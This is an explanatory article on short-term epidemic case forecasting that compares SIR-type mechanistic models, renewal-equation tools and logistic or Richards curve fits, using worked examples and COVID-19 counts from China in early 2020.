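# Mechanistic and curve-fitting models for short-term epidemic case forecasts, and the limits of one-day-ahead accuracy

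## What a case forecast predicts, and two ways of making one

During an epidemic, health authorities publish counts of cases, usually every day or every week. A case forecast estimates future counts. Modellers make such forecasts for seasonal influenza, and made them on a large scale for COVID-19, using two broad types of model. A mechanistic model uses equations for how infection passes between people. A curve-fitting model instead extends a pattern in the past counts, such as a simple S-shaped curve or a pattern learned by a neural network.

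### From infection to official count

Official case counts lag behind infections. A person catches the virus, falls ill some days later (or never notices), seeks a test, waits for the laboratory, and enters the count when the result reaches the authorities. For the first months of COVID-19, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated a mean of 4.85 days from infection to symptoms. Patients then took another 5.14 days on average to reach hospital in Britain, and 2.62 days in Singapore. From mid-March 2020, people in Britain with symptoms generally got a test only if they were admitted. In the German data behind the modelling study *Relaxing restrictions at the pace of vaccination increases freedom*, half of the test results came back the day after the test and 30% the day after that, and reporting took one more day.

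The cases reported on a Monday come from infections on many earlier days. The same epidemic has one curve by date of infection, another by date of first symptoms and a third by date of report, and most case forecasts predict the third. Sorting cases by date of symptoms follows the course of infection more closely, but the counts for the latest days are too low because many people who are already ill have not yet been recorded. Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020), in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, advise modellers either to correct for these missing cases or to drop the last few days.

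Many infections are never reported. The share that is reported, called the reporting fraction, cannot be determined from case counts alone (Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2025). Using plausible ranges for unmeasured quantities, their paper, *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, projects that six weeks after one infected person arrived, Michigan might have had about 4,100 reported cases and about 54,000 infections a day. Some of the infections behind that gap would never be reported, and others had not been reported yet. A low reporting fraction does little harm to a forecast of reported cases as long as it stays constant, because reported cases then rise and fall in proportion to infections. If the fraction changes because testing expands or officials alter the case definition (the criteria a patient must meet to be counted), reported cases can change even when infections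 do not.

### Three counts from the same reports

"The number of cases" can mean new cases (those first reported on a given day), the cumulative count (all cases reported so far), or the currently infected count (the cumulative count minus reported recoveries and deaths). The invented figures below start from a cumulative count of 1,000, which includes 200 people who have already recovered or died.

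| Day | New cases | Recoveries and deaths that day | Cumulative count | Currently infected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 60 | 1,120 | 860 |
| 2 | 110 | 80 | 1,230 | 890 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 1,330 | 890 |
| 4 | 90 | 120 | 1,420 | 860 |
| 5 | 80 | 130 | 1,500 | 810 |

New cases fall throughout, while the cumulative count keeps rising. The cumulative count can fall only if officials correct their records. The currently infected count rises, stays the same for a day, and then falls. Unlike the other two counts, it depends on how promptly hospitals report recoveries.

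### Horizon, growth rate and reproduction number

A forecast's horizon is how far ahead it predicts. Horizons of days to weeks are commonly called short-term and those of months to years long-term, as in *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues, 2023).

The growth rate is the proportional change per day in the count being forecast, so it depends heavily on which count that is. On day 5 in the table, new cases shrank by 11%, the currently infected count shrank by 6% and the cumulative count grew by 6%. For theoretical work, modellers usually define the growth rate, written r, as the daily change in the natural logarithm of new cases, which nearly equals the proportional change when the change is small. The doubling time is ln(2)/r, or about 0.69/r. In March 2020 British cases grew at about 0.24 per day, a doubling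 time of just under three days. Pellis and colleagues found that this growth continued for nine days after the government told people with symptoms to isolate, and that daily cases rose about eightfold in that time.

The reproduction number is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Pellis, Birrell and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time*, distinguish the basic reproduction number, R₀, which applies when everyone is susceptible and behaves as usual, from the effective one, which applies under current immunity and behaviour. An epidemic grows when the number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. The number doesn't measure how fast this happens, because a value of 2 means that infections double with each generation of the disease, and a generation might last three days or three weeks.

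Converting between the growth rate r and the reproduction number requires an outside estimate of the generation interval, the time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. In the simplest case, where every interval has the same length T, the reproduction number equals e^(rT). At the British growth rate of 0.24 per day, a three-day interval gives about 2.1 and a six-day interval about 4.2. With more elaborate assumptions, Pellis and colleagues obtained values from 2 to 5 from a single growth rate of 0.25 per day, mainly because nobody knew how much transmission occurred before symptoms. Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022), in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*, caution that growth rate estimates also depend on an assumption about how to smooth noisy daily counts.

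### The SIR equations

The best-known mechanistic model is the SIR model, which sorts a population of n people into susceptible, infected and recovered. The notation here is that of Chen, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *A Time-dependent SIR model for COVID-19 with Undetectable Infected Persons*, a paper by engineers at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan. S is the number of susceptible people, X the number infected now, and R the number who have recovered or died (not to be confused with the reproduction number R₀). Three equations give their rates of change:

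dS/dt = −βSX/n

dX/dt = βSX/n − γX

dR/dt = γX

The term βSX/n is the number of new infections per day. Each infected person has on average β contacts a day with people drawn at random from the whole population. A fraction S/n of those people are susceptible, and every contact with a susceptible person passes on the infection. Multiplying by X, the number of people now infected, gives the total. Using this term means assuming that a person is as likely to meet a stranger across the country as a colleague, and that people can infect others from the moment they catch the disease. Modellers who find the second assumption too crude add a latent group between S and X.

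The term γX is the number of people who stop being infectious each day. Because γ is constant, an infected person has the same chance of recovering or dying on any given day, however long the infection has lasted, and the average infection lasts 1/γ days. The model counts deaths with recoveries because neither the dead nor the recovered infect anyone. Nobody returns to S, so immunity is permanent. The three equations sum to zero, so the population stays fixed.

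Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/n is close to 1 and the second equation simplifies to dX/dt = (β − γ)X. Infections then grow exponentially at rate r = β − γ. A person who makes β infectious contacts a day for 1/γ days infects β/γ others, so R₀ = β/γ.

Other mechanistic forecasts use the renewal equation, which doesn't divide people into groups. It sets today's expected new infections equal to the reproduction number times the sum of past infections, each weighted by how infectious people are that long after catching the disease.

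### Two forecasts from one series

To forecast day 6 from the same table, a curve-fitter might draw a straight line through the new cases (120, 110, 100, 90, 80) and read off 70.

A modeller using the SIR equations also needs the number of people currently infected and the daily recoveries and deaths. At the start of day 5, 860 people were infected. During the day there were 80 new cases and 130 recoveries and deaths, so β is 80/860, or 0.093, and γ is 130/860, or 0.151. Applying both rates to the 810 people infected at the end of day 5 gives a forecast of 75 new cases and 122 recoveries and deaths for day 6.

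For day 6, the line gives 70 new cases and the SIR equations give 75. For day 13, with the rates held at their day-5 values, the line gives zero and the SIR equations give about 50. An exponential curve through the last two points would have given 71 for day 6 and 31 for day 13. The choice of curve is the curve-fitter's main assumption, and it matters more at longer horizons.

The SIR model's two rates also imply a reproduction number of 0.093/0.151, or 0.62, and can be used to estimate the effect of a policy. If a measure halved contacts, β would halve and the equations would give 38 new cases instead of 75. The slope of a straight line can't be interpreted this way. A well-known University of Washington model fitted a three-parameter curve to cumulative deaths, and *Two Approaches to Predicting the Path of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland,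 likewise points out that none of the three parameters has an epidemiological meaning.

But the figure of 0.62 is reliable only if the calculation counts the right people as infectious. It counts people from the day their case is reported until the day a hospital reports their recovery. Many of them are in isolation during that time, and people with undetected infections may be causing much of the new infection.

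Many working models belong partly to both families. The Cleveland Fed commentary describes most American COVID-19 forecasts as hybrids. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications Across Epidemiological Stages* covers 315 publications on diseases that spread from animals to people, most of them about COVID-19. Of these, 196 use models that learn directly from data, and 119 combine machine learning with mechanistic principles. *Real-time estimation and forecasting of COVID-19 cases and hospitalizations* describes a simple hybrid for hospital regions in Wisconsin, in which forecasters estimated the reproduction number from recent cases, held it constant for seven days and used a renewal equation to produce the forecast. Andronico, Paireau and Cauchemez (2024), in *Integrating information from historical data into mechanistic models for influenza forecasting*, added information from past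 seasons to a mechanistic influenza model, because models without it can produce epidemics unlike any on record. The model of Chen and colleagues is also a hybrid, since its equations are mechanistic but it re-estimates β and γ every day and extrapolates them with a statistical regression.

### What forecasts are for, and how scenarios differ

Short-term forecasts help with decisions that must be made within days. Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, surveyed 143 people involved in COVID-19 policy in 46 countries and interviewed 13. Icelandic officials used projected hospital admissions to justify a rapid expansion of intensive care. In Madagascar, daily forecasts guided where ambulances went, and elsewhere forecasts informed decisions on whether to scale up testing. Using forecasts to time control measures is harder. If cases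 double every three days and measures take nine days to affect the counts, a government that waits until hospitals are half full will act too late.

A forecast is an unconditional statement about what will happen, ideally with probabilities. A scenario describes what would happen if some stated condition held, such as schools closing on Monday, and usually leaves open how likely that condition is. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction and adds that a set of scenarios can become a forecast if it covers the main uncertainties and the modellers give each scenario a probability. Some modellers also use "projection" for a run that keeps present conditions fixed. The SIR run to day 13 above is a projection in that sense, and the halving of contacts is a scenario.

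The difference matters for judging models because anyone can check a forecast against the count when it arrives, but not a scenario whose condition never came about. Policymakers still want scenarios. In the survey by Christen and colleagues, the projected impact of interventions was the most commonly communicated figure, named by 80 of 123 respondents. Brouwer and colleagues call mechanistic models "notoriously poor at forecasting", since real life soon departs from the conditions the equations hold fixed, and recommend them for scenarios instead.

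### The claim about curve fits

Chen and colleagues disagree. They concede that most data-driven and curve-fitting methods for COVID-19 "seem to track data perfectly", but object that these methods lack "physical insights" into the spread of the disease and are "very sensitive to the sudden change in the definition of confirmed cases" in Hubei, the Chinese province around Wuhan, on 12 February 2020. They cite three papers as examples, by Zhao, Zeng and Hu with their respective colleagues, but report no test of those methods alongside their own. Each of the three parts of their claim could be true or false regardless of the others.

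The concession about accuracy includes no figures. Chen and colleagues report one-day errors mostly below 3% for their own model. Whether that is good depends on how large the errors of a curve fit, or of a forecast made without a model, would have been on the same days. The model's accuracy may also not hold for forecasts further ahead.

The criticism about insight concerns what the fitted numbers mean. β and γ are named after transmission and recovery, and Chen and colleagues use them to argue that locking down cities cut transmission. A model can forecast well even when its β is badly wrong about transmission, so this criticism needs evidence separate from forecast accuracy. It also doesn't fit the paper by Zhao and colleagues well, since their stated aim was to estimate the basic reproduction number.

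Robustness is the easiest part to test, because the date of the change of definition is known and the counts before and after it are public. The test has to include the time-dependent SIR model itself, because Chen and colleagues exclude 12 February from their 3% figure, arguing that the change made that day unpredictable.

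## How a compact SIR model forecasts tomorrow's count

The time-dependent SIR model needs two official daily counts, the number currently infected (X) and the number removed (R), meaning everyone reported so far as recovered or dead. From these, Chen and colleagues calculate a transmission rate and a recovery rate for each past day, extrapolate both rates by one day, and apply them to the latest value of X. To forecast further ahead, they feed each day's forecast back in as if it were data.

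### Measuring past rates

Official counts arrive once a day, so Chen and colleagues replace the SIR differential equations with daily steps. They also use the early-epidemic simplification and set S/n to 1. Two equations remain:

X(t+1) − X(t) = β(t)X(t) − γ(t)X(t)

R(t+1) − R(t) = γ(t)X(t)

For past days, only β(t) and γ(t) are unknown, and the two equations determine them exactly:

γ(t) = [R(t+1) − R(t)] / X(t)

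β(t) = [X(t+1) − X(t) + R(t+1) − R(t)] / X(t)

The numerator of γ is one day's recoveries and deaths. The numerator of β is the day's new cases, calculated as the change in the cumulative count, X + R. A rate dated 1 March describes the change in counts from the end of 1 March to the end of 2 March.

Because the model has two free rates for two new observations each day, it fits any past series perfectly, even one unrelated to infection. A close fit to past counts is therefore no evidence for the SIR equations, which can be tested only by their forecasts.

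### Extrapolating the rates with ridge regression

The forecast for each rate is a weighted sum of its last three values plus a constant:

β̂(t) = a₀ + a₁β(t−1) + a₂β(t−2) + a₃β(t−3)

The hat marks a forecast. Engineers call such a formula a finite impulse response filter. The recovery rate has a formula of the same shape with its own coefficients. To find the coefficients, Chen and colleagues apply the formula to past days and minimise

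Σ(β(t) − β̂(t))² + α(a₀² + a₁² + a₂² + a₃²)

The first part is the squared error that ordinary least squares minimises. The second part penalises large coefficients, which turns least squares into ridge regression. The penalty helps because the rates on consecutive days are so alike that least squares can hardly separate their effects. Without the penalty, least squares might put a weight of 5 on one day and −4 on the day before, which fits the past slightly better but magnifies any noise in the newest figures.

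Pimentel and Alves (2025), in *Modification of a Numerical Method Using FIR Filters*, derive the effect of the penalty by splitting the past rates into independent patterns, each with a strength σ. Ridge regression multiplies each pattern's least-squares contribution by σ²/(σ² + α), which leaves strong patterns almost unchanged and nearly removes those that are weak relative to the penalty.

Chen and colleagues set α to 0.03 for the transmission rate and 0.000001 for the recovery rate, which smooths the first far more than the second. They train only on data after 27 January 2020, because earlier counts were too small to show a clear trend. If the formula gives a negative transmission rate, they replace it with zero.

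Pimentel and Alves changed the method and applied it to the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. They kept S in the equations and recalculated the coefficients after each forecast day, treating the forecast rate as a new observation. The recalculation can't make any difference, because the added observation lies exactly on the formula that produced it, so the old coefficients still give the smallest total. The smaller errors they report in some simulations must come from their other changes, which include different penalties and a different number of past days in the formula.

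### One day with Chinese counts

Chen and colleagues' last printed one-day forecast is for 3 March 2020. The table gives the official counts leading up to it. The counts for 29 February and 1 March come from China Daily's *March 1 daily briefing on novel coronavirus cases in China* and *March 2 daily briefing on novel coronavirus cases in China*. The counts for 2 March are the 3 March totals minus that day's changes, which are in the National Health Commission's *March 4* (2020) briefing.

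| End of day | New cases | Recoveries and deaths that day | X | R | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | – | – | 37,414 | 41,837 | 0.0153 | 0.0710 |
| 29 February | 573 | 2,658 | 35,329 | 44,495 | 0.0057 | 0.0815 |
| 1 March | 202 | 2,879 | 32,652 | 47,374 | 0.0038 | 0.0849 |
| 2 March | 125 | 2,773 | 30,004 | 50,147 | to forecast | to forecast |

On 1 March, for example, β is 125/32,652 and γ is 2,773/32,652. The regression turns the three values in each column into a forecast for 2 March. Chen and colleagues print only the resulting counts, 27,433 currently infected and 52,785 removed, but the two rates follow from them: β̂ is 0.0022 and γ̂ is 0.0879. The final step is then

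X(3 March) = (1 + 0.0022 − 0.0879) × 30,004 = 27,433

The totals in Xinhua's *2,652 recovered COVID-19 patients discharged on Chinese mainland March 3* (2020) put the official count of currently infected people at 27,433, exactly as forecast. The match was exact only because two errors cancelled. The forecast implied 67 new cases when there were 119, and 2,638 recoveries and deaths when there were 2,690, so both figures were 52 too low. For new cases, the figure that most directly reflects transmission, that was an error of 44%.

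The regression itself contributed little. Keeping both rates at their 1 March values would have given 27,571, which is 0.5% too high.

The published forecast implies that X falls by 8.6% a day. At that rate, X would have reached 25,082 on 4 March and 19,171 on 7 March. Totals in the National Health Commission's *March 5* (2020) briefing put X at 25,352 on 4 March, so the extrapolation was 1% too low after two days. It was 7% too low after five days, when X was 20,533 according to China Daily's *March 8 daily briefing on novel coronavirus cases in China*. The recovery rate had been rising, but it fell back to 0.076 by 6 March.

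Errors also grow with the horizon in other compact models that forecasters refit daily. Deng (2023), in *Forecast U.S. Covid-19 Numbers by Open SIR Model with Testing*, fitted an SIR variant to the previous 21 days of American data every day from March 2020 to September 2021. Each forecast held the fitted parameters constant. By Deng's measure, the mean error in cumulative cases was 0.5% one day ahead, 4% after a week and about 21% after four weeks. Most of the error came from persistent underestimation.

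### An extrapolated growth rate

When γ is subtracted from β, the removed count drops out:

β(t) − γ(t) = [X(t+1) − X(t)] / X(t)

The right-hand side is the growth rate of X, the number of people currently infected. Anyone could calculate it from X alone without knowing what X counts. The one-day forecast of X is the latest count multiplied by one plus an extrapolated growth rate. Splitting this rate into transmission and recovery affects the forecast only because separate regressions extrapolate the two parts. If both regressions used the same weights for past days, the forecast growth rate would depend only on past growth rates and a constant.

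Setting S/n to 1 reduces the model to this form. In the full SIR equations, infections grow at the rate βS/n − γ. As people catch the disease, S shrinks and growth slows, stopping when S/n falls to γ/β. With a reproduction number of 2.5, that happens when 40% of the population is still susceptible. The full model can therefore produce a curve that rises, bends and falls even if both rates and people's behaviour stay constant. Without S, constant rates give only exponential growth or decline, so any bend in the forecast has to come from the regression, which uses past trends in the rates but no information about their causes.

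Dropping S did not harm the forecasts for China in early 2020, because the 80,151 cases reported by 2 March were about 0.006% of the population and S/n was still almost exactly 1. For the same reason, depletion of susceptible people, the best-known prediction of the SIR model, played no part in ending the growth of the official counts. They stopped growing because the measured β fell, and the model takes that fall from the data.

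In a much larger epidemic, re-estimating β every day would partly compensate for leaving out S. New cases divided by X would measure βS/n, so the estimate of β would fall as people became immune. Next-day forecasts would lose little accuracy. Forecasting several weeks ahead with the regression would require an assumption about how S would keep falling, which the full equations would calculate.

### The reported results

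Chen and colleagues used Chinese counts from 15 January to 2 March 2020. Their one-day errors for the infected count X and the removed count R stay within 3%, except for R on 1, 3 and 5 February and for the excluded days around the change of case definition. The three early errors in R exceeded 3% because R was still small. China Daily's *Feb 6 daily briefing on novel coronavirus cases in China* lists only 1,716 recoveries and deaths by 5 February, so an error of 52 people was enough to exceed 3%. For the 26,302 people infected at that time, the same limit allowed an error of 789.

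These are errors in the currently infected and removed counts, although their abstract describes them as errors in "the numbers of confirmed cases". The paper gives no errors for new cases, which are much harder to forecast in percentage terms, as 3 March illustrates. Chen and colleagues ran no curve fit or simple benchmark on the same data, so their results can't show that the model forecasts better than the methods they criticise, or that it withstands a change of definition better.

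They had more success with the turning point, which they define as the first day on which β is below γ. They forecast three days ahead that it would fall on 17 February. Both rates have X(t) as their denominator, so the turning point is the first day when recoveries and deaths exceed new cases. The National Health Commission's *Feb 17* (2020) briefing lists 2,048 new cases and 1,530 recoveries and deaths for 16 February. Its *Feb 19* (2020) briefing lists 1,749 new cases and 1,960 recoveries and deaths for 18 February. The rates dated 17 February cover the step to 18 February, so the forecast date fits these counts.

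It was, however, a turning point for the number of active cases. Between those two days, new cases fell by 299 while recoveries and deaths rose by 430, so the rise in recoveries and deaths accounted for more than half of the change. If hospitals had discharged patients more slowly, the turning point would have come later even with the same transmission.

The forecast of the final total is harder to give credit for, because almost all of the cases had been reported before the data ended. Chen and colleagues expected around 80,000 cases in all, although their data already contained 80,151. Their forecast was less than 2% below the official total of about 81,400 on 28 March. They also expected the epidemic in China to end at the end of March, about six weeks after the turning point. By 28 March, Hubei was reporting no new cases, and the other provinces together were reporting about 50 a day.

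Chen and colleagues warn that the model is less reliable when X and R are small, because it leaves out chance. With 20 people infected, a single family outbreak can double the measured β. Late reports of recoveries distort X and therefore both rates. Chen and colleagues describe the recovery data of several other countries as noisy, and they also calculate reproduction numbers for those countries with assumed recovery times.

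Another weakness appears at longer horizons because the regression puts no upper limit on γ. A value above 1 would mean that more people recover in a day than are infected. Chen and colleagues stop a run when X reaches zero or less. A positive count multiplied by a positive factor never reaches zero, so a run can end this way only through rounding or an impossible recovery rate.

### SIR-X, a model with its own bend

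Maier and Brockmann (2020), in *Effective containment explains subexponential growth in recent confirmed COVID-19 cases in China*, built the slowdown in growth into the SIR equations. They found that from 24 January to 9 February the cumulative count in Hubei grew roughly in proportion to t^2.3, where t is the time elapsed. Doubling the time multiplied the count by about five, which is far slower than exponential growth. Fewer contacts alone would not explain this in an SIR model, since a lower but constant β still gives exponential growth as long as the reproduction number is above 1.

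Their model, SIR-X, therefore removes people from the susceptible group as they withdraw from public life. Written with β for transmission and γ for recovery, as above, the main equations are:

dS/dt = −βSI − κ₀S

dI/dt = βSI − (γ + κ + κ₀)I

dC/dt = (κ + κ₀)I

S is the share of the population still susceptible and in circulation, I is the share infected but not yet identified, and C is the share counted as confirmed cases. The containment rate κ₀ applies to everyone, healthy or infected, and represents lockdowns and voluntary caution. The quarantine rate κ applies only to infected people with symptoms.

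Early on, infection removes very few people from the susceptible group, S, so S falls approximately as e^(−κ₀t). Unidentified infections then grow at the rate βe^(−κ₀t) − (γ + κ + κ₀). The first term shrinks every day, so growth slows and then turns into decline, even though every rate in the model is constant.

Maier and Brockmann fixed the average infectious period at eight days and the reproduction number of an uncontrolled epidemic at 6.2. They then fitted κ, κ₀ and the initial number of unidentified infections for each province. The fitted values for Hubei, listed in the earlier version of their paper, *Effective containment explains sub-exponential growth in confirmed cases of recent COVID-19 outbreak* (2020), imply that about 7% of the remaining susceptible people withdrew each day. Growth would then reach zero after 16 days, with 30% of the population still in circulation. The data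 begin on 21 January, so this agrees with the peak in unidentified infections that Maier and Brockmann place at about 7 February.

The SIR-X fits used only counts from before 12 February and forecast final totals of 51,000 in Hubei and 12,600 in the rest of mainland China. Both forecasts already appear in the paper's earlier version, dated 19 February. By 28 March the official totals were 67,800 and 13,600. The Hubei forecast was 25% too low, but most of the gap consists of the roughly 15,000 cases that the new case definition added in one day. If that day's clinically diagnosed cases are excluded from the official total, the Hubei forecast was 4% too low. The forecast for the other provinces was 7% too low. These forecasts are a better test than the time-dependent SIR model's forecast of about 80,000, because much more of the epidemic was still ahead when the SIR-X data ended.

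SIR-X forecasts a plateau because its equations eventually remove every susceptible person. Maier and Brockmann point out that real populations can't isolate so completely, so they expected their totals to be somewhat too low. The equations also don't let anyone leave isolation, so when a city reopens, SIR-X keeps forecasting decline and can't produce a second wave unless the modeller changes it.

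The fit is also only weak evidence for the particular mechanism. In the earlier version, the share of isolation that comes from general containment, κ₀/(κ₀ + κ), ranges from 0.01 in Hainan to 1.00 in Hunan, and Maier and Brockmann caution against overinterpreting such values because many parameter combinations give similar curves. A variant in which only infected people are quarantined also fits if the population at risk is very small from the start. Susceptible people run out quickly in both models, but the two assume different policies.

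### The renewal equation in EpiEstim and EpiNow2

Forecasters who use the renewal equation need no recovery data. In the form that Banholzer and colleagues use, it is

E[Iₜ] = Rₜ Σⱼ wⱼ Iₜ₋ⱼ

Here Iₜ is the number of new infections on day t, E[Iₜ] is its expected value, and Rₜ is the reproduction number on that day (not the removed count). The weights wⱼ add up to 1 and describe the generation interval. For example, w₃ is the share of onward infections that happen three days after a person's own infection. The modeller takes these weights from other studies, estimates Rₜ from recent cases, and runs the equation forward.

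In the earlier invented example, new cases on days 1 to 5 were 120, 110, 100, 90 and 80. Suppose that 20% of onward infections occur after one day, 50% after two and 30% after three. The weighted sum of earlier cases is then 111 for day 4 and 101 for day 5. Those two days had 170 cases in total, and their weighted sums total 212, so the estimated reproduction number is 170/212, or about 0.80. The weighted sum for day 6 is 91, and multiplying it by 0.80 gives a forecast of 73 new cases.

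A wrong generation interval changes this forecast only slightly. If every onward infection occurred after exactly one day, the estimated reproduction number, Rₜ, would be 0.89 and the forecast 72. If the delay were three days, they would be 0.74 and 74. The modeller uses the same weights to estimate Rₜ and to run the equation forward, so most of the error cancels in the forecast, but not in the estimate of Rₜ.

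Banholzer and colleagues assumed a mean generation time of 4.2 days (95% interval 3.3 to 5.3), based on studies of transmission. The SIR equations also imply a generation time, though modellers rarely state it. If γ is constant, the mean is 1/γ days, so the Chinese value of 0.085 for 1 March would give almost 12 days. That is a plausible length for a hospital stay, but it is nearly three times the mean that Banholzer and colleagues used.

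EpiEstim, a widely used software package, estimates Rₜ over a moving window. Banholzer and colleagues tried windows from one day to two weeks. Longer windows give smoother estimates but respond later to changes in growth. The package combines the cases in the window with a prior distribution, which represents the modeller's beliefs before seeing those cases. The prior used here had a mean of 1.10 and a standard deviation of 0.04, which pulls the estimate towards 1.10 about as strongly as 750 observed cases would. This has little effect in a large American state but could determine the forecast in a small outbreak.

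The EpiEstim forecasts simulated future cases from many values of Rₜ, each drawn from the estimate for the last window and kept constant. As with the time-dependent SIR model, constant conditions soon lead to exponential growth or decline, so EpiEstim forecasts worst around a peak or a new lockdown, when Rₜ is changing. Reporting delays make this worse. The method as applied here treats the curve of reported cases as the curve of infections shifted by a fixed number of days, so the latest estimate of Rₜ describes transmission before the delay. It also doesn't adjust for weekdays, and its simulated counts follow a Poisson distribution. For 1,000 expected cases, that distribution has a standard deviation of about 32, much less than the swings that weekend reporting can cause.

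EpiNow2 extends the same equation to address several of these problems. It treats infections as unobserved and links them to reported cases through uncertain delays, covering both the incubation period and the wait for a report. It also adjusts for weekdays, allows more scatter in the counts, and can let Rₜ drift from week to week. Unlike EpiEstim, it can account for the fall in new infections as the susceptible population shrinks. However, the modeller must supply delay distributions as well as a generation time. Most people infected this week have not been reported yet, so the estimate of current transmission rests largely on the assumption that it resembles transmission a week or two ago.

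## How curve-fitting models make the same forecast

To forecast by curve fitting, a modeler chooses a formula for the case count as a function of time, adjusts its parameters until the curve is close to the past counts, and evaluates the formula at later dates. The simplest formulas have two parameters, while neural networks can have millions. Extra parameters let a curve take more shapes, but short epidemic series often contain too little information to determine their values.

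### Exponential and logistic curves

An exponential curve has a starting count C₀ and a growth rate r:

C(t) = C₀e^(rt)

The logarithm of an exponential curve is a straight line, so a modeller can fit the curve by drawing a line through the logarithms of the counts. Each day's forecast is e^r times the one before, where r is the daily growth rate. Because the growth rate is fixed, the curve is suitable only for short horizons. At the British growth rate of 0.24 per day in March 2020, 1,000 cases would become 5,400 after a week and 1.8 billion after 60 days.

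The logistic curve adds a ceiling:

C(t) = K/(1 + exp(−r(t − m)))

Here C is the cumulative count, K is its final size, m is the day on which it reaches half of K, and r is the initial growth rate. A computer fits the curve by finding the values of K, m and r that minimise the squared differences from the reported counts. The forecast of tomorrow's new cases is C(t+1) − C(t). New cases peak at m and then fall exactly as fast as they rose.

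The cumulative count grows at the relative rate r(1 − C/K). While C is small compared with K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and K has almost no effect on the curve. Counts from the rising phase therefore contain little information about K. In the invented example below, curve A has K = 10,000, r = 0.25 and m = 18.4, while curve B has K = 40,000, r = 0.24 and m = 24.9.

| Day | Curve A | Curve B |
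|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 101 |
| 2 | 163 | 163 |
| 4 | 266 | 263 |
| 6 | 431 | 424 |
| 8 | 691 | 681 |
| 10 | 1,091 | 1,089 |
| 11 | 1,359 | 1,374 |
| 17 | 4,134 | 5,222 |
| 24 | 8,022 | 17,848 |
| Final size | 10,000 | 40,000 |

Up to day 10 the curves differ by less than 2%, which ordinary reporting noise would hide, so a modeller on that day would have no good reason to prefer either. The choice hardly affects the next day's forecast. The two cumulative forecasts are 1% apart, and the forecasts of new cases, 268 and 285, are 6% apart. After a week the gap between the curves is 26%. After two weeks curve B is more than twice as high as curve A, and it ends up four times as high.

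### A logistic curve as a transmission model

The logistic curve also solves a simple transmission equation. If nobody recovers in the SIR model (γ = 0), everyone is either infected or susceptible, so S = n − X and the equation for infections becomes

dX/dt = βX(1 − X/n)

This is the logistic equation with r = β and K = n. The same formula is a mechanistic model if the modeller sets K to the size of the population, and a fitted curve if the modeller estimates K from the case counts.

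The overlap extends to the full SIR equations. In *Phenomenological and mechanistic models for predicting early transmission data of COVID-19*, Miyama, Jung and colleagues (2021) use a classic approximate solution of these equations, in which new cases follow a symmetric bell curve. Daily new cases in a logistic model follow a curve of the same shape, and the researchers class the approximation as "phenomenological", their word for curve fits. One of their mechanistic models is little more than two exponentials. Infections grow at one rate until the lockdown of 28 January 2020 and at another afterwards, and each infection is counted after a delay for incubation and reporting. They acknowledge that this model has features of both classes.

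The symmetric bell approximates the SIR model well only when the reproduction number is close to 1. With a reproduction number of 2.5, infections in the exact equations grow at 1.5γ per day at first and decline at only about 0.7γ per day at the end.

### Richards and generalised logistic curves

Two common extensions of the logistic curve each add one parameter. The Richards curve follows

dC/dt = rC(1 − (C/K)^a)

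with the solution C(t) = K[1 + exp(−ra(t − m))]^(−1/a). The exponent a controls the asymmetry. When a is 1, the curve is logistic and new cases peak when the count reaches half of K. When a is 0.5, they peak at 44% of K, which leaves a longer decline. When a is 3, they peak at 63% and then stop more abruptly.

The generalised logistic curve changes the early growth instead:

dC/dt = rC^p(1 − C/K)

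With p = 1, the count grows exponentially at first, and with p = 0, it rises by the same number each day. For values of p between 0 and 1, it grows roughly as a power of time, with exponent 1/(1 − p).

In *Real-time forecasts of the 2019-nCoV epidemic in China*, Roosa, Lee and colleagues (2020) fitted both curves to cumulative counts starting on 22 January 2020, and refitted them daily from 5 to 9 February. For the provinces outside Hubei, their last fit gave p = 0.67, so cumulative cases at first grew roughly with the cube of time.

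The extra flexibility makes r harder to interpret. In the Richards fit for the same provinces, r was 2.25 per day, which would mean a ninefold increase every day if it were the actual growth rate. But the fit also gave a = 0.08, and an exponent that small makes the term in brackets slow growth from the start. By the time the count reached 1% of K, the growth rate would have fallen to 0.69 per day.

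For Hubei, the final-size estimates changed drastically within four days. The table also includes the sub-epidemic model, which adds several curves together. Its K₀ is the size of the first curve.

| Data up to | Generalised logistic, K | Richards, K | Sub-epidemic, K₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | 68,730 | 82,180 | 429,000 |
| 6 February | 67,484 | 86,990 | 85,500 |
| 7 February | 41,700 | 43,616 | 38,200 |
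| 8 February | 40,253 | 41,427 | 41,500 |
| 9 February | 38,134 | 37,585 | 37,500 |

The Richards curve fitted the past about equally well on all five days, with a typical error of about 265 cases, so no one could have foreseen from the quality of the fit that the estimate of K would halve. The 95% confidence intervals were little help either. The interval for the Richards K ran from 50,940 to 139,290 on 5 February and from 35,974 to 40,128 on 9 February. The two intervals don't overlap, although both are for the same final total.

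Roosa and colleagues calculated these intervals by adding random noise to the fitted curve 200 times and refitting each time, then running 30 simulations from each refit for the forecasts. The intervals show how much chance scatter could change the forecast if the formula is right, but they don't allow for a wrong formula. They also chose cumulative counts because these are more stable than new cases. Part of that stability is artificial because each total contains all the earlier ones, and a fit that treats the totals as separate evidence will look more certain than it should.

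The official total for Hubei on 28 March was 67,800, or about 54,500 without the clinically diagnosed cases that the new definition added in one day. The generalised logistic curve's estimate of the final size, K, on 9 February was 30% too low even against the lower figure. For the other provinces, both curves estimated final sizes within 2% of the official total of 13,600. Those provinces had reported 10,189 cases by 9 February, about three quarters of their total, while Hubei had reported only about half of the lower figure.

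The generalised logistic fit for Hubei also gave p = 0.99, meaning almost pure exponential growth at the start. For nearly the same days, Maier and Brockmann described the Hubei count as growing with t^2.3, far slower than an exponential. The descriptions differ because either a lower p or a lower K can slow growth in the logistic formula, and in this fit the slowdown came from K. This affects the forecast because the logistic curve must level off at K, while a power of time can keep growing.

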